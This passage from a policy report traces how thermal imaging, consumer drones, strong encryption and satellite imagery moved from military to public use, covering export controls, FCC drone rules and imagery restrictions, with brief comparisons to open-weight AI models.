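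Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, criticized the second part of the test. He pointed out that manufacturers had made thousands of thermal imagers and that anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. He also thought the test worked backwards, because the protection would disappear as intrusive devices spread, just when the threat to privacy was growing. Scalia answered that thermal imaging was clearly not routine, and he kept the test unchanged.

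In this report's terms, Stevens was measuring legal access, while Scalia was measuring something closer to ordinary use. The Court set no threshold for ownership or price, so it is hard to say whether a $199 phone attachment has since changed the answer.

### From military drones to the camera drone

The US Air Force began photographing China and Vietnam from unpiloted jets in 1964. Israel used small drones that transmitted live video over Lebanon in 1982. The closest military ancestor of the consumer drone is probably the Pointer, a hand-launched plane of about four kilograms that sent back video. American troops used it in the 1991 Gulf War.

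The French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone in 2010 for $299. It had four propellers and two cameras, and its owner flew it from a phone over Wi-Fi, within a range of about 50 metres. Hobby shops had sold four-propeller toys since around 1999, but without video most would not meet any useful threshold. In January 2013, DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, released the Phantom for $679. It came ready to fly and used GPS to hold its position in the wind. Most people count it as the first mass-market camera drone, although buyers had to attach their own camera until a version with one built in arrived later that year.

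Short-range aerial video took about 20 years to reach consumers, counting from the Pointer to either product. Legal, affordable and usable access arrived almost together, which is unusual; with GPS they arrived decades apart.

### Phone parts and free software

The US Army flew a four-propeller helicopter in 1922 and gave up on it, in part because the pilot could hardly control it. The design is mechanically simple. Two propellers turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting forces cancel, and the aircraft tilts when the propellers on one side spin faster than those on the other. But it isn't naturally stable, so something has to sense every small tilt and correct it hundreds of times a second. A cheap computer with good motion sensors can do this easily, though a person can't.

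For most of the twentieth century, good motion sensors were used mainly in missiles and airliners. Then carmakers wanted them for airbags, Nintendo for its Wii game controllers, and phone companies for rotating the screen. Manufacturers learned to etch the moving parts into silicon and made the sensors by the hundred million, and the price fell to about a dollar. One early hobbyist drone project, MultiWii, was named after the Wii controllers its builders took gyroscopes from.

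Phone sales also paid for the development of many of the other parts: small cameras, Wi-Fi radios, GPS chips, efficient processors and light lithium batteries. Chris Anderson, a magazine editor who started a drone company, called this the "peace dividend of the smartphone wars". People bought those hundreds of millions of phones for reasons unrelated to drones. This is the clearest contrast with the image intensifier, whose cost fell only as fast as demand from armies and a few boat owners could lower it.

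The remaining piece was the software that balances the drone, which hobbyists and university researchers wrote and gave away in projects such as ArduPilot, begun around 2009, and PX4, from a Swiss university. Anyone can download these programs, change them and load them onto a circuit board that costs less than a restaurant meal. A person who can't buy a finished drone can therefore build one from parts, and export controls do little to restrict parts that are also used in phones.

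### Back to the battlefield

Armed groups quickly began using consumer drones. The Islamic State flew shop-bought quadcopters over Iraq and Syria to scout, and by early 2017 it was using them to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul. DJI responded with a software update that stopped its drones from flying over large parts of both countries. The update worked only if owners installed it and didn't tamper with it, and it didn't affect home-built drones running open software. Similarly, a developer can add restrictions to a closed AI model after release, but can't impose them on copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

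*The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) describes far heavier drone use in Ukraine than by the Islamic State. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies used DJI's folding camera drones to find targets and direct artillery. DJI stopped selling in both countries that April, but its drones kept arriving through other countries. Soldiers also began using racing drones, which hobbyists fly while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's nose. Strapping an explosive charge to one makes it a guided weapon for around $500. Civilians had raced these drones for years before any army used them in large numbers, so the lag from military to consumer use is negative for this capability.

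Ukraine then built an industry on the hobbyists' designs. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He recalled that people had doubted him when he first promised one million. The defence ministry's October figures cover only its procurement agency. The agency's orders had grown 5.5-fold from the same months a year earlier, and deliveries to it almost 3.7-fold (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That headline wrongly presents the deliveries as national production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent, not 370.

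*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September that drones carry out about 95 percent of battlefield strikes. He was arguing for an "Army of Robots" at the time, and outsiders can't easily check the number. Even if the share were much lower, a design from the hobby market would have displaced artillery as the main weapon of a large war.

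### What consumers did not get

Consumer drones can carry a camera, or at worst a small bomb, a few kilometres and fly for half an hour. The military Predator flew over the Balkans in 1995, stayed up for most of a day and carried missiles in combat from 2001. Its successor, the Reaper, costs tens of millions of dollars with its ground equipment, and crews fly it by satellite from another continent. After 25 years, no private person can buy anything like these aircraft.

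Several things keep large missile-armed drones out of consumers' reach. Phones don't use jet engines, long-range satellite links or guided missiles, and no other industry has paid to develop cheap versions. Governments also restrict the missiles directly. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, about 35 countries agree to be especially strict about exporting drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

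This boundary is moving, at least for states. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The current rate is roughly 110,000 a year, or about one-ninetieth of the 10 million. Many are cheap, small-engined aircraft that open software can fly. These one-way weapons go to an army, so they don't end the consumer lag, but they suggest that the Reaper's price is a poor guide to how long the lag will last.

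### The American attempt to reverse access

The United States is now trying to reverse some of the access consumers gained to drones. DJI dominates the American drone market, and officials fear that its drones could send data to China or fail on command. A law passed in December 2024 gave the government a year to complete a security review of DJI. If it missed the deadline, the company would go on the Covered List, a blacklist kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, and it approves nothing on that list.

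On 22 December 2025 the FCC went further and added all foreign-made drones and critical drone parts to its Covered List. The rule applied only to new models, so shops could keep selling models already approved and owners could keep flying them (FCC, 2025). The agency later exempted some drones that the Pentagon had vetted and, in June 2026, toy drones.

Two proposals from July 2026 would close the gap for older models. The first, of 17 July, covers previously approved foreign drones and parts, as well as DJI's communications and video equipment, according to the law firm Akin (2026). The second, released on 21 July, would ban the import and sale of "military-grade" foreign drones. People often call it the August notice because it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 3 August.

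In it the FCC (2026) lists seven kinds of equipment, any one of which is enough:

- drones that weigh 55 pounds or more at takeoff
- drones that can spray pesticides
- drones with a thermal camera
- drones with LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser
- docking stations where drones land and recharge
- drones designed to carry military equipment
- drones that fly in coordinated swarms, including those in light shows

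The agency sets no minimum performance for the cameras or lasers. By this definition, a thermal sensor no better than the $199 phone attachment of 2014 makes a drone military-grade, and some iPhones have had LiDAR since 2020. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, calls the definition extremely broad and expects it to cover many purely commercial products.

The FCC expects little economic harm because it thinks hobbyists are unlikely to fly military-grade drones. But Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) points out that three of DJI's ordinary camera drones, the Air 3S, Mini 5 Pro and Avata 360, use LiDAR, one of the listed features, to avoid hitting trees. The Mini 5 Pro weighs about as much as a large apple. Rescue teams, farmers and building inspectors rely on several of the other listed features.

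There is a reasonable case for the rule. A thermal camera makes a drone better at finding people in the dark, and the agencies that advised the FCC worry about surveillance, stolen data and dependence on a rival's factories. The FCC also counts billions of dollars of new investment in American drone makers since December 2025. But the rule would restrict a supplier much more than a capability, because American-made drones with the same features would stay on sale. That distinction may not matter much to hobbyists, since Skydio, the best-known American maker, stopped selling to consumers in 2023.

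Enforcement has already run into difficulties. DJI and its suppliers moved some final assembly to countries such as Malaysia when tariffs rose, according to Space War. The FCC plans to act against several companies it suspects of selling DJI products under their own names, according to Moon's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (2026). DJI is also fighting its separate listing by the Pentagon as a Chinese military company. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a new review of that listing, which remains in force during the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

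Owners could keep flying the drones they already have. Timm suggests that the FCC might stop them from using some features, but the agency rules this out in its notice. Public access would shrink slowly as batteries wear out and crashes use up the spare parts. The military-grade ban was still a proposal on 1 December 2026. It would take effect 180 days after the FCC publishes a final decision, so even a decision that month would leave these drones on sale until about June 2027.

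## Knowledge that can be copied: strong encryption

Only a handful of factories make good night-vision tubes, so officials who want to control the tubes know which factories to watch. An encryption method, by contrast, is a set of instructions that anyone who has it can copy perfectly and pass on. The United States still regulated encryption as a weapon for most of the fifty years after the Second World War. Academics independently discovered the most important methods within a few years of the first government to do so, but most people's phones and browsers did not use them automatically until about four decades later.

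### Why longer keys are stronger

An encryption method, or cipher, combines a message with a secret number called a key, which a computer stores as a string of bits (0s and 1s). An eavesdropper who knows the cipher can try keys until readable text appears, and if the cipher is well designed, there is no faster way to read the message. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. On average, the eavesdropper has to try half of them.

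A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1996 an MIT student broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, according to *Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1996 National Research Council study. The computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key.

Key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, because someone may find a mathematical shortcut for breaking it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found one for some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Attackers have long known some shortcuts for breaking public-key encryption, which most secure connections use today, so its keys have to be much longer. A 512-bit key of that type is far weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key.

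### Two discoveries of the same method

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient need the same key, which they have to share before they can send anything secret. Governments sent keys by couriers with satchels handcuffed to their wrists, the programmer Philip Zimmermann told a US court in the 1990s (*Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*). Private individuals couldn't do that, so cheap computers alone would not have let them communicate securely.

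James Ellis worked on this problem in the 1960s at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only that person could do because no one else knew what the noise was. An eavesdropper would hear only a jumble, although the two callers had never exchanged a key. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether a written message could be protected the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in theory. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

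Ellis was weak in number theory and left finding a practical method to others. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a quick way to recover them from a large enough product.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a simple way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, works out 3^6 (729), divides it by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same with 3^7 and sends Ann 11. Ann then raises 11 to the power 6, Ben raises 15 to the power 7, and each divides the result by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key. The eavesdropper has seen only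 3, 17, 15 and 11. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, that wouldn't be enough to work out the key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two academics in California, proposed public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976 and published the same key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, according to *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Diffie accepts that the British got there independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

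GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but it was the only group with the idea for only about six of those years, and the only one with a workable method for three and a half. Its lead ended because other people were close to the same discovery. Nobody had leaked anything, and better secrecy could not have extended the lead.

The British also did little with their lead. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan (2016) blamed the high cost of computer processing at the time and admitted that the agency had not been keen to share with outside academics. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks that people working on military problems overlooked commercial and personal ones. He notes that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, never occurred to them. He also wrote that they had not seen their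 method as a way to manage keys, but Ellis describes the armed forces' trouble with keys as the start of the story. The public got public-key encryption from the academics, who intended it for civilians. The engineers' magazine IEEE-USA InSight credits it with enabling online trade worth more than a trillion dollars a year by 2010.

### The 56-bit standard and the machine that broke it

Meanwhile, the US government was choosing an ordinary cipher for civilian use. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed one that IBM had developed, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for protecting unclassified government data. The NSA had advised on the design, and the key had shrunk from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break, or that it had hidden a flaw in the design.

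A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that some of the NSA's other suggestions strengthened DES against a kind of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. The suspicion about a hidden flaw was therefore probably wrong, but the complaint about the key was right, because cutting 72 bits from it made trying every key vastly easier.

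From the late 1970s, cryptographers forecast how the cost of a machine that could try every DES key would fall. Those forecasts proved accurate, according to *The Current State of DES* (1998), in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. In a public contest early in 1998, volunteers pooled tens of thousands of computers and found a key in 39 days. They searched 85 percent of the possible keys, while the winners of the previous contest had searched only 25 percent (Diffie, 1998).

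That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, won the next contest with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. According to EFF, the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the keys. At that speed it could try every 56-bit key in nine and a half days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but a 128-bit key would take billions of times the age of the universe. Diffie argued that nobody could use a huge network of volunteers to read real secrets, because it can't hide what it is doing, but someone could run this machine in private.

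The date a government first built such a machine is still secret, so the lag for breaking DES is unknown. It can't be much more than 21 years, though, because DES became a standard only in 1977.

### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption were armed forces and governments, so the United States put it on its list of munitions. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer.

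In the late 1970s the NSA also tried to restrict academic research. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break the export laws, but the talk went ahead. The agency put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application and later had to drop it. In 1980 researchers began voluntarily submitting papers to the NSA for comment before publication, and the agency asked for few changes. The government could not stop professors from publishing methods, so it then concentrated on controlling which products software companies could ship abroad (Diffie and Landau (2000), *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

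In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed to ease exports of products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's committee could find no technical analysis behind that number and assumed it was a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

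The best-known violation, if it was one, was Zimmermann's. In June 1991 he gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let people encrypt email with public-key methods and keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The Senate was considering a resolution that makers of secure equipment should give the government a way in, and he wanted Americans to have the program before that became law. PGP soon spread abroad. Zimmermann said others had put it on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. The government investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

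In 1995, while Phil Zimmermann was still under investigation, MIT Press published the complete source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book. It was printed in a typeface that a scanner could read, so someone abroad could turn the pages back into software. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the book needed an export licence and never got an answer. When another programmer, Phil Karn, asked to export similar code on a floppy disk, officials ruled that the disk was a defence article.

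The government also tried to build its own access into encryption. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between them, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Almost every written comment on the plan opposed it. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard, but few people bought the chip.

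Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He claimed that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, let him publish the code of his cipher online without a licence. A federal court agreed in 1996, as did an appeals court in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules and persuaded the court there was nothing left to decide. American courts never settled whether the government could license the publication of encryption code.

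The US government loosened its encryption export rules in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. For two years from the start of 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key, the government dropped that condition, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. On 14 January 2000, new regulations removed most limits on key length for ordinary retail products, and people who posted free source code online only had to notify the government.

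Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. Online shopping needed encryption, programmers around the world were collaborating on free software that no single company controlled, and the Pentagon itself wanted to buy commercial products with strong encryption. Congress was also close to voting on a bill that would have forced the change.

### The lags for the idea, the program and the default

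The best start date for products is November 1973, when Cocks devised the first workable method, although GCHQ seems not to have used it for years. The better start date for the idea alone is January 1970, the date of Ellis's proof. The table counts years from both dates.

| What the public got | From Ellis's proof (January 1970) | From Cocks's method (November 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| The idea, at a conference, June 1976 | 6 | 3 |
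| A workable method, April 1977 | 7 | 3 |
| A free program for email, June 1991 | 21 | 18 |
| Default use in a messaging app with a billion users, April 2016 | 46 | 42 |
| Default use for most web pages, early 2017 | 47 | 43 |

The date when most of the web became encrypted depends on whether one counts sites or page loads. Netscape introduced secure web connections in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect card payments. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 539,000 of the million most popular web domains supported encrypted connections in March 2015, though visits to those sites were not necessarily encrypted. In early 2017, Firefox data showed for the first time that more than half of the pages its users loaded came over an encrypted connection.

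The arrival of strong encryption in consumer messaging could be dated to 2011, when Apple's iMessage began encrypting messages automatically, though only between Apple devices. WhatsApp finished turning on encryption for all of its more than one billion users in April 2016, and Facebook Messenger made it the default only in December 2023.

Default use took longest partly because encryption is useful only if the other person has it too. A PGP user had to create keys, collect friends' keys and persuade those friends to install the program. Diffie and Landau describe the same problem for companies, which have to spend a lot at the start and benefit little until nearly everyone uses the system. Customers also rarely buy a product for its security. In 2000, nine years after PGP's release, encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications.

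Websites were also slow to adopt encryption because, until free certificates arrived in 2015, most had to pay for the certificate that proves a site's identity to a browser. The export rules can explain only part of the delay, since they mostly ended in 2000 and large-scale default use came 11 to 17 years later. Default encryption spread quickly once a few companies decided on it, and WhatsApp's users did not have to do anything to get it.

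### What the export controls achieved

The controls were meant to delay the spread of encryption, though people often argue that they did no more than that. According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to intercept messages and wanted to postpone that loss. The useful questions are how long the delay lasted and what was sacrificed for it.

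An intelligence agency can gain from weak defaults even when any determined person can get strong encryption. Its equipment must select which passing messages to record within a fraction of a second. Encrypted messages stand out when few people use encryption, but if most people use it, even in a weak form, the agency can't sort the traffic and its disks fill up.

The export controls did weaken the encryption that many Americans used by default, although no law limited what they could use at home. American companies supplied more than half of the world's information technology and made about half of their sales abroad, so many shipped a single product that met the export limit. Netscape's free download, which foreigners could also get, used 40-bit encryption, while the boxed version sold in American shops could use 128 bits. Most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4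 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often didn't.

It is harder to say how much this slowed the spread of encryption worldwide. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products around the world by March 1996, and critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. But many of the products were poor. One British product accepted a single-character key, and the committee doubted that American products of this kind were any better on average. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, so the controls may have been restricting something few people wanted yet. The committee thought both the rules and public indifference had slowed its spread.

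Diffie and Landau both opposed the controls but judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. For most of those forty years, however, private customers had little use for encryption, and the policy failed within about ten years once they needed it.

The controls did not keep encryption from anyone who badly wanted it. Major powers designed their own ciphers. According to cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), foreigners who wanted the strong version of Netscape could easily get around its location check. American companies hired programmers abroad to write encryption software, because importing it was legal. The National Research Council committee concluded that export controls can slow the spread of products but can't contain the spread of knowledge.

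In the 1990s, web servers had to support both the strong encryption in American browsers and the weak encryption in exported ones, so browser and server began each connection by agreeing on a cipher. Many servers still accepted the weak ciphers after the export rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this.

In the first, called FREAK, an attacker between the browser and the server changes the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export kind. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which some browsers accept because of a bug. The attacker then splits that key into its two primes, which the researchers did in about 7.5 hours on rented computers for $104. Many servers kept using one such key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who split it once could decrypt every connection they intercepted before the restart. Scans found the weak option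 on 36.7 percent of 14 million sites, including the NSA's.

The second, Logjam, attacked the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published. The flaw was in the protocol, the shared rules that browsers and servers follow, so the attack did not need a browser bug. Most of the weak servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations for that number, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked against 8.4 percent of the popular sites that offered encryption.

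In 2015, browser makers and website operators began removing the weak options, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them. The export rules were only part of the cause, since the FREAK attack also needed a programming mistake and server operators had had years to turn off the old ciphers. But the people at risk included Americans, whom the rules were never meant to restrict.

### Ciphers and model weights

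An open-weight AI model, like an encryption program, is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. The National Research Council's committee warned in 1996 that a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could produce any number of others, and the same applies to a model. Investigators could question Zimmermann at an airport, but even convicting him would not have let them collect the copies of PGP. Published model weights are just as hard to recall.

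The 18-year lag before a free program appeared is also a better comparison for misuse than the 43-year lag before encryption was used by default. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards will put up with an awkward installation, just as activists and dissidents did with PGP.

The main difference is that encryption needs very little computing power and large AI models need a lot. A home computer could run PGP in 1991, and a strong cipher takes about as much computing power to run as a weak one. An AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, and a typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who download such a model therefore have to buy or rent expensive machines to run it at a useful speed, and officials can restrict or monitor those machines in a way they never could with the computers that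 run encryption. Smaller open-weight models fit on a laptop, but they are less capable.

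## Services sold to the public: satellite imagery and gene sequencing

People can get satellite images or have their DNA sequenced without owning a satellite or a sequencing machine. A company owns the equipment, spreads its cost over many customers and sells each of them the results. Hardly any private person could afford the best machines even now, but anyone can look at satellite images for free, and sequencing a whole human genome costs less than many phones. The seller also keeps some control because it can stop selling, and some customers of satellite companies lost access this way in 2025 and 2026.

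### Ground resolution as the threshold

The ground resolution of a satellite image is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres, a car is too small to see and a warehouse is a few pixels. At 1 metre, a car is about four pixels long, which is enough to count the vehicles in a car park. At 30 centimetres, it is about 15 pixels long, and an analyst can often tell a van from a pickup.

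The width of the telescope's mirror limits the resolution. Light spreads a little as it passes through any opening, so two points on the ground merge in the picture if they are closer together than roughly

d = 1.22 × λ × h / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the satellite's height and D is the width of the mirror. The American satellite WorldView-3 orbits 617 kilometres up with a mirror 1.1 metres wide. For light with a wavelength of half a millionth of a metre, the formula gives about 34 centimetres, close to the satellite's actual 31-centimetre pixels. A company that wants a sharper picture has to launch a bigger mirror, which is heavier, or fly lower, where traces of air slow the satellite and shorten its life.

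The first spy satellites used film, which has no pixels. Engineers rated film by the narrowest pair of dark and light stripes it could separate. Showing a pair takes at least two pixels, so halving a film figure gives a rough equivalent pixel size.

### The lag at three resolutions

In August 1960 an American aircraft over the Pacific caught a parachute carrying film from Corona, the first successful spy satellite programme. The film could separate features about 12 metres apart, roughly equal to 6-metre pixels. Gambit, which first flew in July 1963, improved that to about a metre on film. A new version followed in July 1966 and resolved about 60 centimetres or better on film, roughly equal to 30-centimetre pixels. The last date is the least certain and may be a year or two too early.

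Civilian satellite pictures were much coarser at first. Landsat 1, an American government satellite launched in 1972, took pictures with pixels about 80 metres across, and anyone could buy them. Landsat 4 reduced the pixel size to 30 metres in 1982. France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986 and sold black-and-white pictures at 10 metres. A few months later, newspapers and broadcasters were showing civilian satellite pictures of the wrecked Chernobyl reactor. In September 1999 Space Imaging, an American company, launched Ikonos, which had 82-centimetre pixels, and sold its pictures as 1-metre imagery. WorldView-3 was launched in August 2014, and its owner could sell pictures at about 30 centimetres from early 2015.

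| Pixel size | First American spy satellite | First pictures on public sale | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Corona, 1960 | SPOT 1, 1986 | about 25 |
| 1 metre | Gambit, 1963 | Ikonos, 1999 | about 36 |
| 30 centimetres | improved Gambit, 1966 | WorldView-3, 2015 | about 49 |

The lag between military and commercial satellite imagery grew as resolution improved, the opposite of what happened with night-vision tubes. American spy satellites went from a resolution of 6 metres to about 30 centimetres in six years, while commercial satellites took 29 years to go from 10 metres to 30 centimetres.

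The lag for 1-metre imagery would shrink to 29 years if it were measured to 1992, when Russia began selling 2-metre film from its own spy satellites. By the halving rule, that film was about as sharp as Ikonos images. But buyers usually got scans with pixels of about 2 metres, often of old photographs, and they couldn't rely on getting a new picture of a particular place.

In April 2005 Google added satellite pictures to its web maps, and in June it released Google Earth, with pixels of about 60 centimetres over many cities. Both were free and required no contract or special software skills. Counting from 1963, usable access to 1-metre pictures took about 42 years. Within two years, British soldiers in Basra reportedly found printouts in insurgents' homes of Google Earth pictures showing the soldiers' own bases, and Google then replaced the pictures with older ones.

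Web maps also show that resolution alone is an incomplete threshold. Their pictures were often months or years old, so they could help someone find a building but not follow a convoy. Spy agencies wanted recent pictures of places they chose. The nearest public equivalent came around 2017, when Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of small satellites, began photographing almost all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres, which is much too coarse to identify a vehicle.

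Access can also depend on pricing policy. When a private company ran Landsat's sales, a scene cost as much as $4,400. In 2008 the US government made every Landsat picture free, and distribution of pictures from the same satellites rose from about fifty a day to several thousand within a few years.

### How foreign sellers moved American limits

Part of the delay was deliberate US policy. A secret 1978 directive from the Carter administration limited American civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 metres. France's SPOT 1 satellite matched that limit in 1986, and the Soviet Union began selling 5-metre photographs the year after. The Reagan administration dropped the limit in 1988, when buyers could already get sharper images abroad.

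Russia's 2-metre sales had a similar effect. Congress passed a law in 1992 that made it easier for companies to get satellite licences, and in March 1994 the Clinton administration explained how it would apply the law. Under the White House's *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, the government would look favourably on any satellite whose pictures were "available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace", with SPOT and Landsat given as examples. An American company could therefore match its rivals, including those that had only announced their plans. The maker of Ikonos received its licence a few weeks later.

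The policy required companies to use government-approved encryption, so that officials could deny the pictures to others in a crisis, and a transmission format that the government could read. Companies also had to tell the government about significant deals with new foreign customers. If national security, treaty obligations or foreign policy was at risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to limit what it photographed or sold, a power people in the industry call shutter control. The secretary had to consult the Defense or State Department first, and cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the president.

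The licences also kept a limit on sharpness, and GeoEye-1 shows its effect unusually clearly. The satellite, launched in September 2008, took pictures with 41-centimetre pixels, but its American licence required the company to degrade them to 50 centimetres before selling them to most customers. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let the company's new owner, DigitalGlobe, sell them at full sharpness, and allowed pictures down to 25 centimetres starting six months after WorldView-3 entered service. For nearly six years, only the licence had kept the sharper pictures from the public. This resembles selective availability in GPS, except that a private company had to degrade its own product.

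By 2020 the rules were based on comparison with foreign sellers. That May the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which licenses American imaging satellites, issued *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*. According to The Space Review, the rule sorts satellites into three tiers by comparing them with what is already on the market. A satellite whose pictures are substantially the same as those from foreign systems goes in the lowest tier and faces few rules, since restricting it would achieve little. The rule removed most operating limits, including limits on resolution, and barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

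Satellites with no equivalent anywhere stayed under temporary conditions. In August 2023, NOAA lifted many of those conditions too, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The agency acknowledged that they had kept companies from "offering their full remote sensing capabilities to the public".

A rule tied to the foreign market works only if officials keep track of that market. Since 1997 an American law has forbidden US companies to sell pictures of Israel sharper than those that foreign companies sell. Officials applied it as a limit of 2 metres until July 2020, when they changed it to 40 centimetres. The European company Airbus had been selling pictures at about 50 centimetres since around 2012. For those eight years buyers could get sharp pictures of Israel from Airbus, so the main effect of the old limit was that American companies lost sales.

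Only a minimum lag can be given for 10-centimetre satellite images, because they have not yet reached the public. American spy satellites are generally thought to have achieved that resolution by the 1970s. The lag had therefore already passed 45 years in March 2025, when Albedo, an American start-up, launched its first satellite designed to take such pictures from a much lower orbit.

### Withdrawing the pictures

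The US government appears never to have used its formal power to order a shutdown of commercial satellite imaging, but it has restricted access in other ways. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its Ikonos satellite pictures of the country. The deal kept the pictures from newspapers for about two months.

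In March 2025 the US government used its position as a customer of the American company Maxar to suspend Ukraine's access to satellite images, which Ukraine had been getting through a US government programme. Washington was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia at the time, and it restored the accounts within about a week, after talks in Saudi Arabia. France continued to share its own satellite intelligence in the meantime. Maxar kept photographing the war, and other customers could still buy the pictures.

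The restriction in 2026 was much broader. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Planet Labs delayed new pictures of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers by email that it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, Reuters, 2026). The hold covered pictures taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the end of the war (The American Bazaar, 2026). Vantor, formerly Maxar's imagery business, also restricted access (New Space Economy, 2026).

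Officials requested the hold but did not order it, and the email printed in the Columbia Journalism Review described it as voluntary. Planet had said it imposed its earlier delay because an enemy might use the pictures to target allied and NATO personnel and civilians. That is a serious reason, since a day-old picture of an air base shows where the aircraft are parked. But the restrictions hurt people who had been using the same pictures to check both sides' claims about the war. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reported that news organisations relied on them to verify strikes and assess damage in places reporters couldn't reach.

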